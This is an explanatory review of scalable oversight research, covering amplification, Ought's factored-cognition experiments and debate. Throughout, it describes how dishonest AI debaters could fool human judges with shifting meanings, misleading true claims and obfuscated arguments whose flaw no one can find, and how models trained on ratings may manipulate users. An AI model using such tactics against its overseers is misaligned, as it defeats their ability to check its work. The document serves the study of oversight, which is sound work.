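# How alignment research agendas found their own hidden assumptions

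## What scalable oversight proposals promise and where assumptions hide in them

Scalable oversight is a branch of AI alignment, the research that tries to make AI systems reliably do what people want. It studies how to supervise AI systems on tasks whose results people cannot judge unaided. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), Dario Amodei and colleagues defined the problem in 2016 as using limited human oversight effectively in training. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) emphasize ability, asking how people can supervise systems that may outperform them on most of the skills a task requires.

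Between 2016 and 2021, researchers, many of them at OpenAI, proposed several scalable oversight methods and argued that they would work in principle. For one method, they proved a theorem about an idealised version. Some of these arguments later turned out to depend on conditions that nobody had stated or tested. Whether the methods work in practice is still an open question. *Comprehension Audits* reports no known documented case of a leading AI company using such a protocol in production, and Engels (2025) wrote in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* that it was unclear how well oversight itself scales as AI systems improve.

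### Why people cannot simply grade the work

Machine learning needs a training signal, meaning a label, score or reward that marks one output as better than another. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, sorted tasks by where that signal comes from. A program can compute who won a game of Go, and a person can judge driving by watching it. Neither method works for designing a city's transit system, because no single person can take in enough of the facts to judge the design, and its effects on the city take about ten years to see.

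Cost is a separate obstacle, even where a person could judge a model's output in principle. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) gives the example of a language model that drafts contracts. A misplaced comma in a contract can cost millions, so an expert must read the whole document closely to produce a trustworthy label for a single training example.

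Developers who lack a good signal usually fall back on a substitute that they can measure, such as how satisfied users report themselves to be. Christiano and colleagues warned that a system trained hard on such a substitute may learn to keep up fraudulent appearances or to manipulate users into high ratings. No intent to deceive is necessary. Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell pointed out in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) that a system trained on human judgements may have no notion of truth apart from the answers people prefer. (Researchers later gave the name human simulator to a model that answers what its supervisor would believe.)

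### Splitting the judgement into parts

The proposals relied on recursion. A person who cannot judge a whole answer splits the judgement into parts, and keeps splitting them until each is small enough to check.

The hypothesis behind this, called factored cognition, is that people can split hard thinking into small pieces and give each piece to someone who sees nothing else. Ought, a non-profit research group, began testing it with volunteers in 2018. To multiply 47 by 36, for example, one person can give 40 × 36 to one helper and 7 × 36 to another, then add their answers, 1,440 and 252, to get 1,692. Neither helper needs to know what the number is for. A problem from the middle of a mathematics textbook may be harder to split, because it relies on concepts that students spend weeks learning from the earlier chapters, and a stranger with fifteen minutes to work on it doesn't know them.

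An idealised form of the hypothesis is called HCH, short for "humans consulting HCH". Elizabeth Barnes, then a researcher at OpenAI, explained it on Daniel Filan's podcast AXRP using the example of choosing where to go on holiday. The person asks copies of themselves about flight prices, climates and travel restrictions, and each copy may consult further copies, forming a tree. The answer at the top approximates what the person would say with far more time and help. Every node is a person trying to answer well, and the safety argument infers from this that the whole tree will answer well too. That inference is a substantial claim about what happens to judgement when it is divided among many copies of a person.

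Iterated amplification (IDA) turns the tree into a training procedure. Christiano and colleagues described it as a loop:

1. A person receives a question and thinks of subquestions that would help.
2. Copies of the current model answer the subquestions, and the person combines the replies into an answer.
3. Supervised learning trains the model to give that combined answer directly, without the subquestions.
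4. The improved model takes over as the assistant, and the loop starts again.

To save human time, a second model learns to imitate the person's choices and produces most of the training data.

In one of their test tasks, a rule σ sends each of 64 items to some other item, and the model must find where item x lands after many applications of the rule. The decomposition uses the identity σ²ᵏ(x) = σᵏ(σᵏ(x)). Finding where x lands after sixteen steps splits into finding where it lands after eight, then where that item lands after another eight. The model starts out untrained and first learns the shortest chains. With help from copies of itself, it can then solve chains twice as long, and it trains on those answers next. Eventually it answers questions about long chains without splitting them up, although nobody gave it the correct answers to them.

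On five such tasks, the method learned almost as fast as ordinary training on correct answers. It needed tens of thousands of example decompositions, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of labelled examples. But a hand-written program did the decomposing in place of a person, and Christiano and colleagues wrote that their experiments did not show whether people can decompose interesting real tasks. They also named the key assumption that a person can coordinate several copies of the model to do better than one copy alone. For the transit system, copies would estimate costs, look for risks and compare how well two designs serve different passengers, and a person would weigh the results.

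They argued that the assumption requires little, since ten copies that do only 10% better than one still yield a useful signal, and human organisations routinely do better than that. But this argument covers only a single turn of the loop. Errors can build up over many turns, and they did so slightly even in the toy tasks, because a correct answer at one level required several correct answers from the level below.

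In recursive reward modelling, another 2018 proposal, people likewise split a hard evaluation into simpler ones that they can supervise and recombine, according to *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026).

### Debate and the theorem behind it

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes training AI systems through competition instead of cooperation. Two AI debaters see a question, and each commits to an answer. They take turns making short statements, and a human judge then decides who gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, and the judge's verdict determines the training reward.

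Irving and colleagues illustrated debate with a choice of holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes two weeks. The exchange continues until one side has nothing to add that would change the judge's mind, without anyone listing all the advantages of both places. Similarly, in Go, the reason an opening move is best lies in an enormous tree of possible continuations, but a novice can learn something about the whole tree by watching one game between two strong players and counting the score. A single line of argument can stand in for all the others provided that both debaters choose their strongest move at every turn. Irving and colleagues rested the method's usefulness on the central claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and they said that whether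 this is true in any particular setting is an empirical question.

"AI Safety via Debate" supports its proposal with a result from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them. The result replaces the human judge with a simple program that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length n, such as n² or n³, rather than exponentially, like 2ⁿ. Working alone, this judge can settle the problems in the class P. With one AI system that gives it solutions to check, it can settle those in NP, whose solutions are easy to verify once found, like a completed sudoku. With two debaters who play perfectly for a polynomial number of turns, it can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that can be solved with a polynomial amount of memory.

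PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. The time may be exponential, since the computer can reuse its memory. The class includes perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of moves, and simulating a physical system of modest size for an exponential number of steps.

The proof is short. A textbook theorem states that every yes-or-no question q in PSPACE has an equivalent of the form

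∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = 1,

where H is a polynomial-time check. In words: there is an opening statement such that, whatever the reply, there is a further statement, and so on, after which the check comes out true. That formula describes a debate. Alice chooses x₀, x₂ and the other even-numbered statements, Bob chooses the odd-numbered ones, and the judge runs H at the end. If the true answer is yes, Alice can always win; if it is no, Bob can.

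Counting prime numbers is one of the paper's examples of this. There are 168 primes up to 1,000. Suppose Alice claims 170. The rules require her to say how many are in the lower half of the range, and she correctly answers 95. That commits her to 75 in the upper half, which has only 73. Bob points to the upper half, Alice has to split it in the same way, and they repeat this until, after about ten rounds, they disagree over a single number. The judge tests whether that number is prime, having otherwise only added and subtracted.

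Bob, however, has to know the true count in every range. For numbers of up to 400 binary digits, the debate takes only about 400 rounds, but the best counting method Irving and colleagues knew would need roughly 2²⁰⁰ steps, far beyond any computer. The theorem avoids this difficulty by assuming both debaters have unlimited computing power. Irving and colleagues offered the theorem as an analogy and did not expect trainable systems to reach all of PSPACE.

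"AI Safety via Debate" (2018) reported only modest experiments. In the main one, an image classifier acted as the judge and had to recognise a handwritten digit from six pixels. It was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were chosen at random and 88.9% when an honest and a lying debater took turns choosing them. A search program with full access to the judge played both sides. The result depended on a rule that made the liar name its false digit in advance. Without that rule, the honest side won only 74.4% of games. Debate in ordinary language remained a proposal because the dialogue systems of 2018 were far too weak for it.

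The complexity class PSPACE can be defined by adversarial games of polynomial length, which resemble debate, or by recursions of polynomial depth, which resemble amplification. For this reason, *AI safety via debate* treats debate and amplification as approximately equivalent, with similar demands on human ability. A condition that fails for one is therefore likely to cause problems for the other.

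### Three kinds of hidden assumption

A hidden assumption is a condition that the argument for a proposal needs but that was unstated or untested when the proposal was published. The debate proposal contains three kinds.

Unwritten assumptions are the hardest to guard against. Irving and colleagues listed ten reasons for worry, including biased judges, unstable training and security holes, but none concerned a debater that shifts the meaning of its own words. In the debates between people that Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update*, one problem was that a dishonest debater could say something ambiguous early on and later claim whichever meaning suited the moment. The rules of the experiment with handwritten digits had prevented this, because a digit named in advance has only one meaning. The central claim about lying and refuting covered every possible trick, but it was too broad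 to tell an experimenter which ones to try.

Papers on debate presented other conditions for its success as open questions. Irving and colleagues asked whether people are good enough judges, given their tendency to accept arguments for what they already believe, and said that only experiments could tell. The next year, Irving and Askell conjectured that debate may help judges above some threshold of ability reach better answers than they could alone, while below it the debaters exploit the judge's biases and make matters worse. They stressed that the threshold was only an intuition. It was also unclear whether training would be stable. Two debaters might learn honesty and forget how to expose lies for lack of practice, and one of them might then start lying again.

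The remaining kind of assumption holds in principle but fails with any amount of computation a developer could use. Irving and colleagues had openly stated that their theorem gives the debaters unlimited computing power, but nobody had tested the hope that real debaters could manage without it. Barnes and Christiano recalled that people had expected trained models to have clever internal shortcuts and to unpack for the judge only the few parts of a huge argument that mattered. The two came to think this was too optimistic, partly because people playing the dishonest side could build obfuscated arguments, which are long arguments whose flaw neither debater can locate. They concluded that if the debaters have only polynomial time, a judge can trust only conclusions in a smaller class called MA, roughly those with a written proof short enough to check directly.

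Brown-Cohen and colleagues made the related criticism in 2023 that the honest side in the original framework may have to simulate an exponential number of steps, and that the theory leaves open whether liars gain an advantage once computing power is limited. Even a polynomial number of steps can be too many. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* describes computations that are short in the form an AI system uses but far too long for it to write out in the form a person can judge. If the length of the written-out form grows as the square of the original, a million steps become a trillion.

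### How such assumptions come to light

Four kinds of evidence have exposed assumptions like these. In some experiments, human volunteers play the AI systems, an approach Irving and Askell recommended so that research need not wait for better models. In a counterexample search, one researcher proposes a training strategy and another invents a consistent scenario in which it fails. Formal proofs show that a goal is unreachable, or that a method works under listed conditions. Training runs apply the method to real models.

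Kinds of evidence can be compared by their lead time, which is the interval between the publication of a proposal and the publication of the assumption that failed. They can also be compared by how much money, researchers' time and computing they took, and by what they cannot show. If people fail to break a set of debate rules, a stronger AI system might still succeed, and Barnes told Filan that she did not expect strong assurance from such tests. An invented scenario may never arise in practice. A theorem such as the PSPACE result holds only for its idealised debaters. Training runs have to wait for suitable models, and as late as 2022 Bowman and colleagues noted that no system yet broadly exceeded human abilities, so the central case of overseeing such a system could not be tested.

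## Human experiments on splitting work into small pieces

Researchers could test factored cognition without AI by having people work through software that hid each person's work from the others. Ought (2018) built Mosaic, a web program that showed each participant one question at a time and joined the questions into a tree. By the end of the year, Ought had run about 100 participant-hours of experiments, half with Mosaic and half with a simpler program called Relay.

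### Producing answers in pieces

For most of the Mosaic sessions, Ought used reading-comprehension questions from the SAT, the American university entrance test. Seven to ten people from OpenAI and similar organisations worked online for an hour. Each usually had 90 seconds to read a question and either answer it or write subquestions for someone else. Questions that take one person five to ten minutes took a group at least one to two hours, so the groups solved only a few of those they attempted.

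This result doesn't contradict the argument for iterated amplification, which requires only that a group outperform a single member working under the same limits. But it did expose an assumption the experimenters had to make, that a tree of subquestions would stay small enough to finish. Every split takes time, because someone has to write a subquestion that a stranger can understand and someone has to read the reply. Ought responded by adding "oracles", participants with full background information and unlimited time. They answered the routine subquestions directly, so the others could work on the ones where splitting might fail.

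Relay arranged the work in a chain rather than a tree. Each participant spent ten minutes on a puzzle from Project Euler, a website of mathematical programming problems, then passed notes and code to the next person. Ninety-eight people signed up, made 281 attempts on 40 problems and solved four. One problem passed through 41 players, none of whom fixed a one-line bug in the code. A chain like this works only if each newcomer can understand and trust the inherited work within the time limit, and ten minutes was often too short.

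Four out of 40 is weaker evidence against splitting than it looks. The 281 turns come to about 70 minutes per problem, and a single programmer would have needed between 20 and 90 minutes, so many relays got no more time than one person would have used. Some participants also couldn't have solved the problems alone, which makes it hard to attribute the failures to splitting. Ought called all its 2018 experiments exploratory and said that they weren't meant as substantial evidence for or against factored cognition, which so far seemed "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard".

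### From producing answers to checking them

In March 2019 Ought switched from factored generation to factored evaluation. In factored generation, participants split up a task, such as listing all the nouns in a sentence, to complete it. In factored evaluation, they split up the work of judging answers that someone else has produced, such as deciding whether "dog" or "cat" is the better answer to a request for the nouns in a sentence.

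Ought gave several reasons for favoring factored evaluation over factored generation. Its staff had found that factored generation required extremely large trees for any interesting task. They could shrink a tree by letting oracles answer whole branches and letting an adversary choose which branch to open, but that was already close to factored evaluation. If experts or trained models can produce good answers, it also makes sense to use those answers and spend the effort on judging them. Evaluation suits machine learning too, because a comparison between two answers can serve as a reward, whereas a demonstration doesn't show which mistakes are worse when a model imitates it imperfectly.

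The remaining reason was that checking is often easier than producing. Ought's example was a sudoku, which is much quicker to check than to solve. Anyone can check a sudoku because its rules are short and settle every case, but no such rules decide whether a critic liked a record. Ought then ran experiments to test whether checking stays easy when the checker has no rules and can't read the material.

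The design worked as follows:

1. A judge receives a question about a text, such as what the author of an album review on the music site Pitchfork thinks of the album. The judge can read at most 650 characters, which is too few for the review.
2. Two experts who can read the whole review each propose an answer. One is honest, and the other tries to make the judge accept a plausible wrong answer.
3. The judge can ask the experts up to six questions before deciding. Neither expert can lie about quotations or where they appear in the text, so quotations are the one thing the judge can rely on.
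4. Each question starts a new round with a different judge, who has to choose between an honest and a malicious answer to that question under the same rules.
5. The recursion ends when a judge chooses an answer without asking anything.

By October 2019 more than 60 people were working a combined total of over 150 hours a week on these experiments. Ought reported that it had not yet shown the method worked reliably, and described three obstacles.

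Participants did not discover good strategies for questioning, although Ought had set up the experiment as a game and expected them to do so as they tried to win. Many of the strategies they found worked only for Pitchfork reviews and the rules of the game. Ought's staff and collaborators designed others, but none was sufficient on its own. In one, the judge always asks the experts what procedure to use for choosing between the answers, then follows it. In another, the experts set out a complete argument in a standard format at the start. The argument for HCH assumes that everyone in its tree is trying to answer well. These participants were trying to win and still lacked a method for splitting questions, so the argument must also assume that people already have such a method or can find one.

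Participants also made mistakes, however skilled they were, and a malicious expert could win because of a single misreading. The chance of at least one mistake grows with the size of the tree. If an answer depends on 42 judgements, each judge is right 95% of the time, and errors are independent, the chance that all 42 are right is about 12%. Ought began giving the same subtask to several people and letting them vote, which works only if most of them usually get it right. In this example, having three people vote on each judgement would raise the chance to about 74%.

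The trees also kept growing, even after the switch from producing answers to checking them. If every judge asks all six questions, three layers contain 6 + 36 + 216 = 258 subquestions. In an extreme case, 22 participants worked through 195 assignments on 42 subquestions for more than two months without answering the original question. Ought then introduced a variant called Most Interesting Branch, in which the experts agree to explore one path through the tree and concede the rest. This keeps the tree small, but like debate, it requires the honest expert to know which path will expose the false answer.

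### Arguments about film reviews

Ought's most fully documented experiment followed in January 2020. In *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*, William Saunders and colleagues replaced the judge's questions with short written arguments. An expert read a review by the film critic Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it, for example that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. The expert had to be at least 90% confident that the claim was true or at least 90% confident that it was false. The expert then argued that the claim was true, even if they believed it was false, using subclaims that were each supported by quotations. A different expert added quotations meant to undermine each step.

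Each judge saw one step, without the review, and estimated either how likely a subclaim was, given the quotations, or how likely the main claim was, assuming the subclaims were true. At least four people judged each step. The researchers combined the estimates for each step into one number and accepted the main claim only if every step passed a threshold. For comparison, other judges rated the claims with no evidence, or with quotations attached directly to the main claim. The researchers collected 2,722 judgements.

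| What the judges saw | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| The claim and quotations | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
| One step of an argument with subclaims | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

The method rejected nearly all the false claims, but it also rejected more than half of the true ones. The reported accuracy is also inflated, because the researchers chose the threshold and the way of combining estimates for each row after seeing the data. That fitting alone gave judges with no evidence an accuracy of 55%. With other settings, accuracy for the full arguments varied widely. It was 67% with almost the lowest estimate for each step and a threshold of 29%, and 55% with the median and a threshold of 75%.

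The results depended so much on the settings because the judges disagreed. Ought published no overall agreement rate, but its plot of every estimate for 207 steps shows that people who saw the same evidence for the same claim often gave very different probabilities. They also tended to believe what they read, with most of the average estimates above 50% even for false claims. This is a problem for voting, which cancels errors only when they point in different directions.

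The false claims that judges accepted exposed another assumption, that a flaw in an argument will be visible inside one of its pieces. One claim was that a film features a group of high-school activists, supported by quotations that called the characters "rich kids" and "slumming brats". A reader of the whole review could tell that they were immature adults, partly because one was a college graduate, but the evidence was scattered through the text and the opposing expert could quote only 200 characters. In another case, the subclaims showed that a reviewer was glad a film had spread despite a ban in China, but not that the reviewer was glad its political message had spread, as the main claim said. The judges overlooked the gap, and the opposing expert couldn't point it out because no quotation could show that something was missing.

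Saunders and colleagues listed several weaknesses in their design. Ought employees who knew the purpose of the experiment wrote both the claims and the arguments, and they were told to choose claims that suited arguments of this size. Some judges of the longer arguments also saw more text than the judges who had only quotations. Even so, the two groups performed about equally well. Factored cognition needs deeper trees to outperform shallow ones, which the experiment didn't establish.

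### What the failures imply for trained models

Ought ended its factored evaluation experiments around this time and turned to building Elicit, an AI research assistant. Evans posted a summary, *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments*, on the forum LessWrong. Another user, Wei Dai, commented that the experiments didn't seem very conclusive and asked what they implied for alignment schemes based on factored cognition.

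The experiments don't refute iterated amplification. A few dozen people with hand-made strategies can't run a tree as large as the method calls for, and they had no helpers that improved with each round of training. Ought had also designed the experiments to find a setup that worked. If judges had reliably found the honest answer, that would have been good evidence for the method. But when a tree failed, the experiments couldn't show whether the cause was careless participants, a poor strategy, or a question that really couldn't be split.

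The failures are still worth taking seriously because in iterated amplification a model learns to split questions by imitating people. If people can't find good ways to split a kind of question, more computing power won't supply the missing examples. A model could get around this only by discovering better ways to split questions than its teachers found, and the people supervising it would then have to judge splits that they couldn't have produced.

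Ought had begun to study this in 2019 with GPT-2, OpenAI's language model of that year. It trained the model to split questions into steps. To find how many cells a tiny frog has, for example, the model should estimate the volume of the frog and the volume of a cell, then divide. The model's steps matched the human steps 15% of the time. A system built on GPT-2 correctly answered about 30% of a separate set of questions that require several web searches.

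### Decomposition by language models

The research collective EleutherAI tested OpenAI's 2020 model GPT-3 on nested arithmetic such as (9 + (1 − 3) × 7) × 6. On the simplest problems, the model was right 66% of the time when it saw ten examples worked out step by step and wrote its own steps, compared with 15% when it answered directly. With three levels of nesting, the figures fell to 17% and 1.6%. At that depth, about 80% of the individual steps contained mistakes.

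This was only a partial test of factored cognition, because the model could see all its earlier steps. EleutherAI also tried a version in which separate calls to the model split up a calculation and recombined the results. Accuracy was 22% at the first level and under 1% at the third, though direct answers were even less accurate. On multiple-choice word problems, where the model had to work out which calculations to do, it still scored close to the 20% expected from guessing after it was shown worked solutions.

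Recent models are far more reliable on small steps. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of discs between three pegs without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. The 20-disc version takes 1,048,575 moves. In each call, a small model, GPT-4.1 mini, received the strategy, the previous move and the current position, and chose one move. The system sampled answers until one was three votes ahead of every other, and it discarded answers that were too long or badly formatted, since these were more often wrong. It completed the puzzle without an error.

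The gain from voting follows from a formula. If each answer is right with probability p, a winner needs a lead of k votes, and the task has s steps, the chance of finishing without an error is at least roughly

(1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)⁻ˢ.

At one error per thousand answers, a single vote per step gives practically no chance of completing a million steps. Requiring a lead of three votes raises the chance to about 99.9%. The formula assumes independent errors, and the model's errors came close to that, since no step failed in both of two runs on the same 10,000 sampled steps. Ought's judges shared a tendency to believe false claims, so their errors were much further from independent. Meyerson and colleagues supplied the strategy and the division into steps, and left open how a system could find a good division itself.

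In *Recursive Language Models*, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) let models choose how to split the work. Their system keeps a long text outside the model's input, and the model writes code that cuts the text into pieces and sends them to other model calls. On a test that requires comparing nearly every pair of entries in a long list, GPT-5 scored 0.1 out of 100 when it read the list directly, 58 when it could send pieces to a smaller model, and 76 with three layers of calls. It scored 43.9 when it could write code but not make further calls, so much of the gain came from the code. On questions about software repositories, the open model Qwen3-Coder scored lower with further calls (56) than without them (66).

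*Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026) reproduced these experiments with DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2 and again found growing trees. Deeper recursion led the models to make redundant calls, which increased delays and the amount of text they generated and broke the format of their answers.

Yang, Srebro and Li (2026) gave a more favourable theoretical result in *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning*. They proved that every computable problem has a recursive decomposition in which each subtask needs exponentially less text in view than solving the whole problem in one sequence would. The theorem guarantees only that the decomposition exists. A person or model still has to find it, and Ought's participants failed at that step. In their experiment on the board game Go, Yang and colleagues trained a small model on records from an exact search of the game tree, so the decomposition again came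 from outside the model.

Using decomposition for oversight means allowing for a helper that wants the judge to be wrong, as Ought's 2019 design did. In the recursive systems that *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) describes, a call that solves a subproblem returns only its answer, not its working, to the call that requested it. Meyerson and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues scored their systems against known answers, and neither group gave any of the calls a reason to deceive the others.

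## Human experiments on debate and the obfuscated arguments problem

Ought's participants often couldn't find the branch of a tree that would expose a false answer. In a debate, the two debaters do that search. They know more than the judge, and the debate follows only one path through the tree. Debate is also easier to test with volunteers. Barnes pointed out to Filan that a tree with 30 nodes requires 30 people, because no participant may see the whole tree, while a debate requires only two debaters and a judge.

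*AI safety via debate* described an informal human trial of debate. Irving and colleagues built a website where two debaters saw a photograph of a cat or a dog and argued about which it was before a judge who couldn't see it. Each debater could also reveal a single pixel. If Alice says that a small rectangle contains the cat's green eye, Bob might reply that it is a blade of grass, but then he has to explain why there is no green just above or below it. Irving and colleagues found lying extremely difficult and said that the honest debater usually won. They left formal experiments for later. Any dispute in this game can be settled by revealing a pixel, which the rules don't let anyone lie about, but most questions can't be settled by such definite evidence.

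### Physics questions for judges who know little physics

*Writeup*, a report by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues on experiments at OpenAI in the second half of 2019, compares supervising a superhuman system to hiring a physicist. An employer who knows no physics and pays for answers that look good will get lazy and wrong answers. The team looked for rules that would let such an employer reliably get good answers.

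Two people who understood a physics problem debated it before a judge who didn't. One defended the right answer and stayed honest throughout, and the other defended a clearly worse answer. The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short, tricky problems that need little mathematics. One of them asks what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble inside it melts. (The level stays the same, because floating ice displaces its own weight in water.)

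The team had also tried questions about a text, with the judge seeing only quotations from it. They preferred physics because it forces the judge to deal with unfamiliar concepts, as a person supervising a more capable system would have to. They avoided questions that debaters could answer only from observation. For instance, videos show how a slinky behaves, but neither the debaters nor the experimenters could easily find a convincing explanation.

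At first the team planned to show transcripts to many online workers and compare their accuracy with two baselines: judges' accuracy with no information, and their accuracy after reading a single explanation that might be right or wrong. The workers rushed, so the team switched to better judges who could question the debaters. Even with clever, motivated judges who spent about an hour on a question, the debates didn't work reliably. The team then set a target that needed no baseline, which was for judges to find the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes of reading. This was quicker to measure and suited the purpose better, because the argument for debate depends on honesty having a systematic advantage, not just a slight edge.

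Barnes and Christiano later screened hired judges with a short test, accepting those who got all five critical-reasoning questions right and at least one easy physics question wrong.

### Problems that new rules could fix

The first debates were free conversations in messages of up to 350 characters, and dishonest debaters won many of them by being evasive. In a debate about a melting iceberg, the honest debater asked whether the result would change if the density of the ice varied. The dishonest debater claimed not to know what varying density meant, then asked another question. The judge lost track of which objections still needed an answer. The argument for debate assumes that one side can force the discussion towards the flaw in the other side's case, but honest debaters often couldn't do this in free conversation.

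Barnes and colleagues therefore gave debates a fixed structure. In each round, both debaters wrote a few claims supporting their position and then objected to each other's. One disputed claim, with the objection to it, became the topic of the next round, and the judge decided the whole debate on the last round, which was supposed to concern something narrow. The debaters chose the topics because a lay judge would only be guessing. If two physicists each say that the other has made a mistake, a listener who knows no physics can't tell which accusation to pursue.

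Narrowing the debate to one claim let the dishonest debater mislead in a new way. They could make several true claims that together suggested a false conclusion, and whichever claim the honest debater picked would turn out to be true. Ought's judges overlooked a gap of this kind in one of the film-review arguments. Barnes and Christiano fixed this by adding a question to every round, asking which overall answer is better given the claims just made. An honest debater who finds no false claim, only a misleading implication, can choose to debate that question. Barnes and Christiano also had debaters argue about which of two answers was better instead of whether a claim was true, since people disagree about whether a sentence such as "The King of France is bald" is false or meaningless.

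Ambiguity was harder to deal with. *Writeup* illustrates it with a debate about prime numbers. A dishonest debater claims there are nine primes up to 20, when there are eight, and supports this by claiming there are five up to 10, when there are four. They get five by counting three primes up to 5 and two "between 5 and 10". If "between" includes 5, there are two, but the total counts 5 twice. If it excludes 5, there is only one. Whichever step the honest debater challenges, the dishonest one can pick the meaning that saves it.

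A single question can clear up a simple ambiguity, but physics debates produced harder cases. One debater argued that when an iceberg's trapped air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower, so it displaces more water and the water spills over. The debater used "the iceberg" to mean the ice and the air in one step, and only the ice in another. With 250 characters for an argument, the honest debater couldn't reliably make a judge see the change in meaning.

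Barnes and colleagues addressed this with cross-examination. The system saves a copy of each debater when it makes a statement, and the opponent can later ask the copy what the statement meant. The copy has no information about which part of the argument is under attack, so it can't choose whichever meaning helps its case. The opponent can ask the same question several times. If the answers agree, the opponent attacks the part of the argument that this meaning makes false. If they conflict, the opponent shows the judge the contradiction.

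Cross-examination also expanded the set of problems that debate can settle in theory. With perfect debaters, the original rules reach only PSPACE, while cross-examination extends debate to NEXP, which contains problems whose solutions may be exponentially long. A debater can only describe such a long solution to the judge vaguely, but cross-examination lets the opponent make the debater commit to any single detail of it.

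Cross-examination puts questions to a copy of a debater, but the experimenters couldn't copy people, so they used substitutes. In one version, a debater who was surprised by an answer in cross-examination could go back to the original statement and replay the debate from there. In another, a teammate who had seen the debate only up to that statement answered the question. Cross-examination also assumes that the honest debater can predict what the copy will say, which is plausible only if both debaters are copies of the same model. Barnes and colleagues worried that training might be unstable, because each debater would need to coordinate with its own copies while remaining unpredictable to its opponent, who is also a copy. They compared this to rock-paper-scissors between teams of identical players with no private way to agree on a move, and thought the game might have no equilibrium.

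The next problem was that debates could loop. When a random draw decided which debater chose the next topic, the dishonest one could keep returning to the same question, so the debate never reached a point simple enough for the judge. Barnes and Christiano made debaters give up a small part of their score each time they chose. An honest debater who knows where the mistake is can give up points several times and recover them by exposing it, while a dishonest debater facing a sound argument loses points each time without finding a mistake.

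Finally, many claims are only probable, and rewarding whoever gives the better answer then favours overconfidence. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true, and the honest debater says 98% while the dishonest one says 99.99%. The dishonest estimate looks better whenever the claim is true, which is 98 times in 100. Barnes and Christiano replaced winning and losing with a score based on the logarithm of the probability each debater gave to the actual outcome. When the claim is true, the dishonest debater scores about 0.02 more than the honest one. When it is false, they score about 5.3 less, because they gave that outcome one two-hundredth of the probability that the honest debater did. On average, exaggerating lowers their score by about 0.09.

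The probabilities of claims can also depend on one another. A dishonest debater may rely on two claims, A and B, that can't both be true. The honest debater doesn't know which is false and would put each at 50%, which makes the pair look more plausible than it is. Under the revised rules, debaters estimate each claim assuming the opponent's earlier claims are true, so the honest debater can express the conflict by giving A 50% and B 0% if A is true. In some arguments, though, the uncertainty was spread over so many steps that none of the revised rules helped.

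### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

The debate rules treated an argument as correct if the opponent couldn't point out a flaw in it. Barnes and colleagues told judges to assume that at least one debater was perfectly honest, so any claim both sides accepted counted as true. Lay judges have little choice but to use such rules, because they can't evaluate a whole physics argument themselves. But the rules rely on the honest debater being able to find the flaw in the opponent's argument.

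Barnes ran into the weakness while playing both sides of a debate about water squirting from two pipes. She believed that, without friction, the two jets must reach equally far, because otherwise someone could build a perpetual-motion machine. As the dishonest debater, she could argue that one jet would go further by citing Bernoulli's principle, which says that pressure is lower where a fluid flows faster. She was fairly sure this argument was wrong, but as the honest debater she couldn't say which step was at fault. A judge might still find the perpetual-motion argument simpler and more convincing, but deciding that way would mean weighing two large arguments against each other, which debate is designed to avoid, and it would work least well in subjects the judge doesn't understand.

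By December 2020, Barnes and Christiano had generalized this into the obfuscated arguments problem. Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a published 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. The primes are very hard to find, but quick tests show that the number itself isn't prime. Suppose the debate is about whether it has any prime factors.

The honest debater presents such a test, together with a proof that the test is reliable. The proof has two steps: a certain lemma is true, and the lemma implies that the test never goes wrong. The dishonest debater argues that there are no factors. The smaller factor of such a number must lie below its square root, so, in a slightly tidied version of the example, the dishonest debater picks a number X in that range and makes two claims:

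1. No factor lies below X.
2. No factor lies between X and the square root.

The honest debater knows that one of these claims is false but can't tell which. A debater who could always tell would be able to factor the number by halving the range about a thousand times. The honest debater can therefore reply only that one of the claims must be wrong. The dishonest debater can likewise insist that one step of the proof is wrong without knowing which.

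Barnes and Christiano didn't think this particular example would defeat debate. Checking the proof about the test is much easier than factoring the number. A judge who understands this can reason that someone would probably have found a mistake in the proof if there were one, whereas a failure to find the factors means nothing. It might also be possible to recognise arguments of this type and ban them. Barnes and Christiano were worried about versions that a judge can't recognise.

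### The construction in formal logic

A second construction works for any false claim F, provided there is a supply of statements that neither debater can tell are true or false. It uses the arrow of formal logic: P ⇒ Q means "if P, then Q", and it is false only when P is true and Q is false. The dishonest debater picks one of the undecided statements, A, and defends F with two claims:

- (1) A
- (2) A ⇒ F

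If A is false, the first claim is false and the second is true. If A is true, the second is false, since it leads from a truth to a falsehood. So exactly one claim is false, and the honest debater has a 50% chance of picking it.

When the honest debater challenges one of them, the dishonest debater splits it again. They defend (1) with another undecided statement B, and (2) with another, C:

- (1.1) B ⇒ A
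- (1.2) (B ⇒ A) ⇒ A
- (2.1) C ⇒ (A ⇒ F)
- (2.2) (C ⇒ (A ⇒ F)) ⇒ (A ⇒ F)

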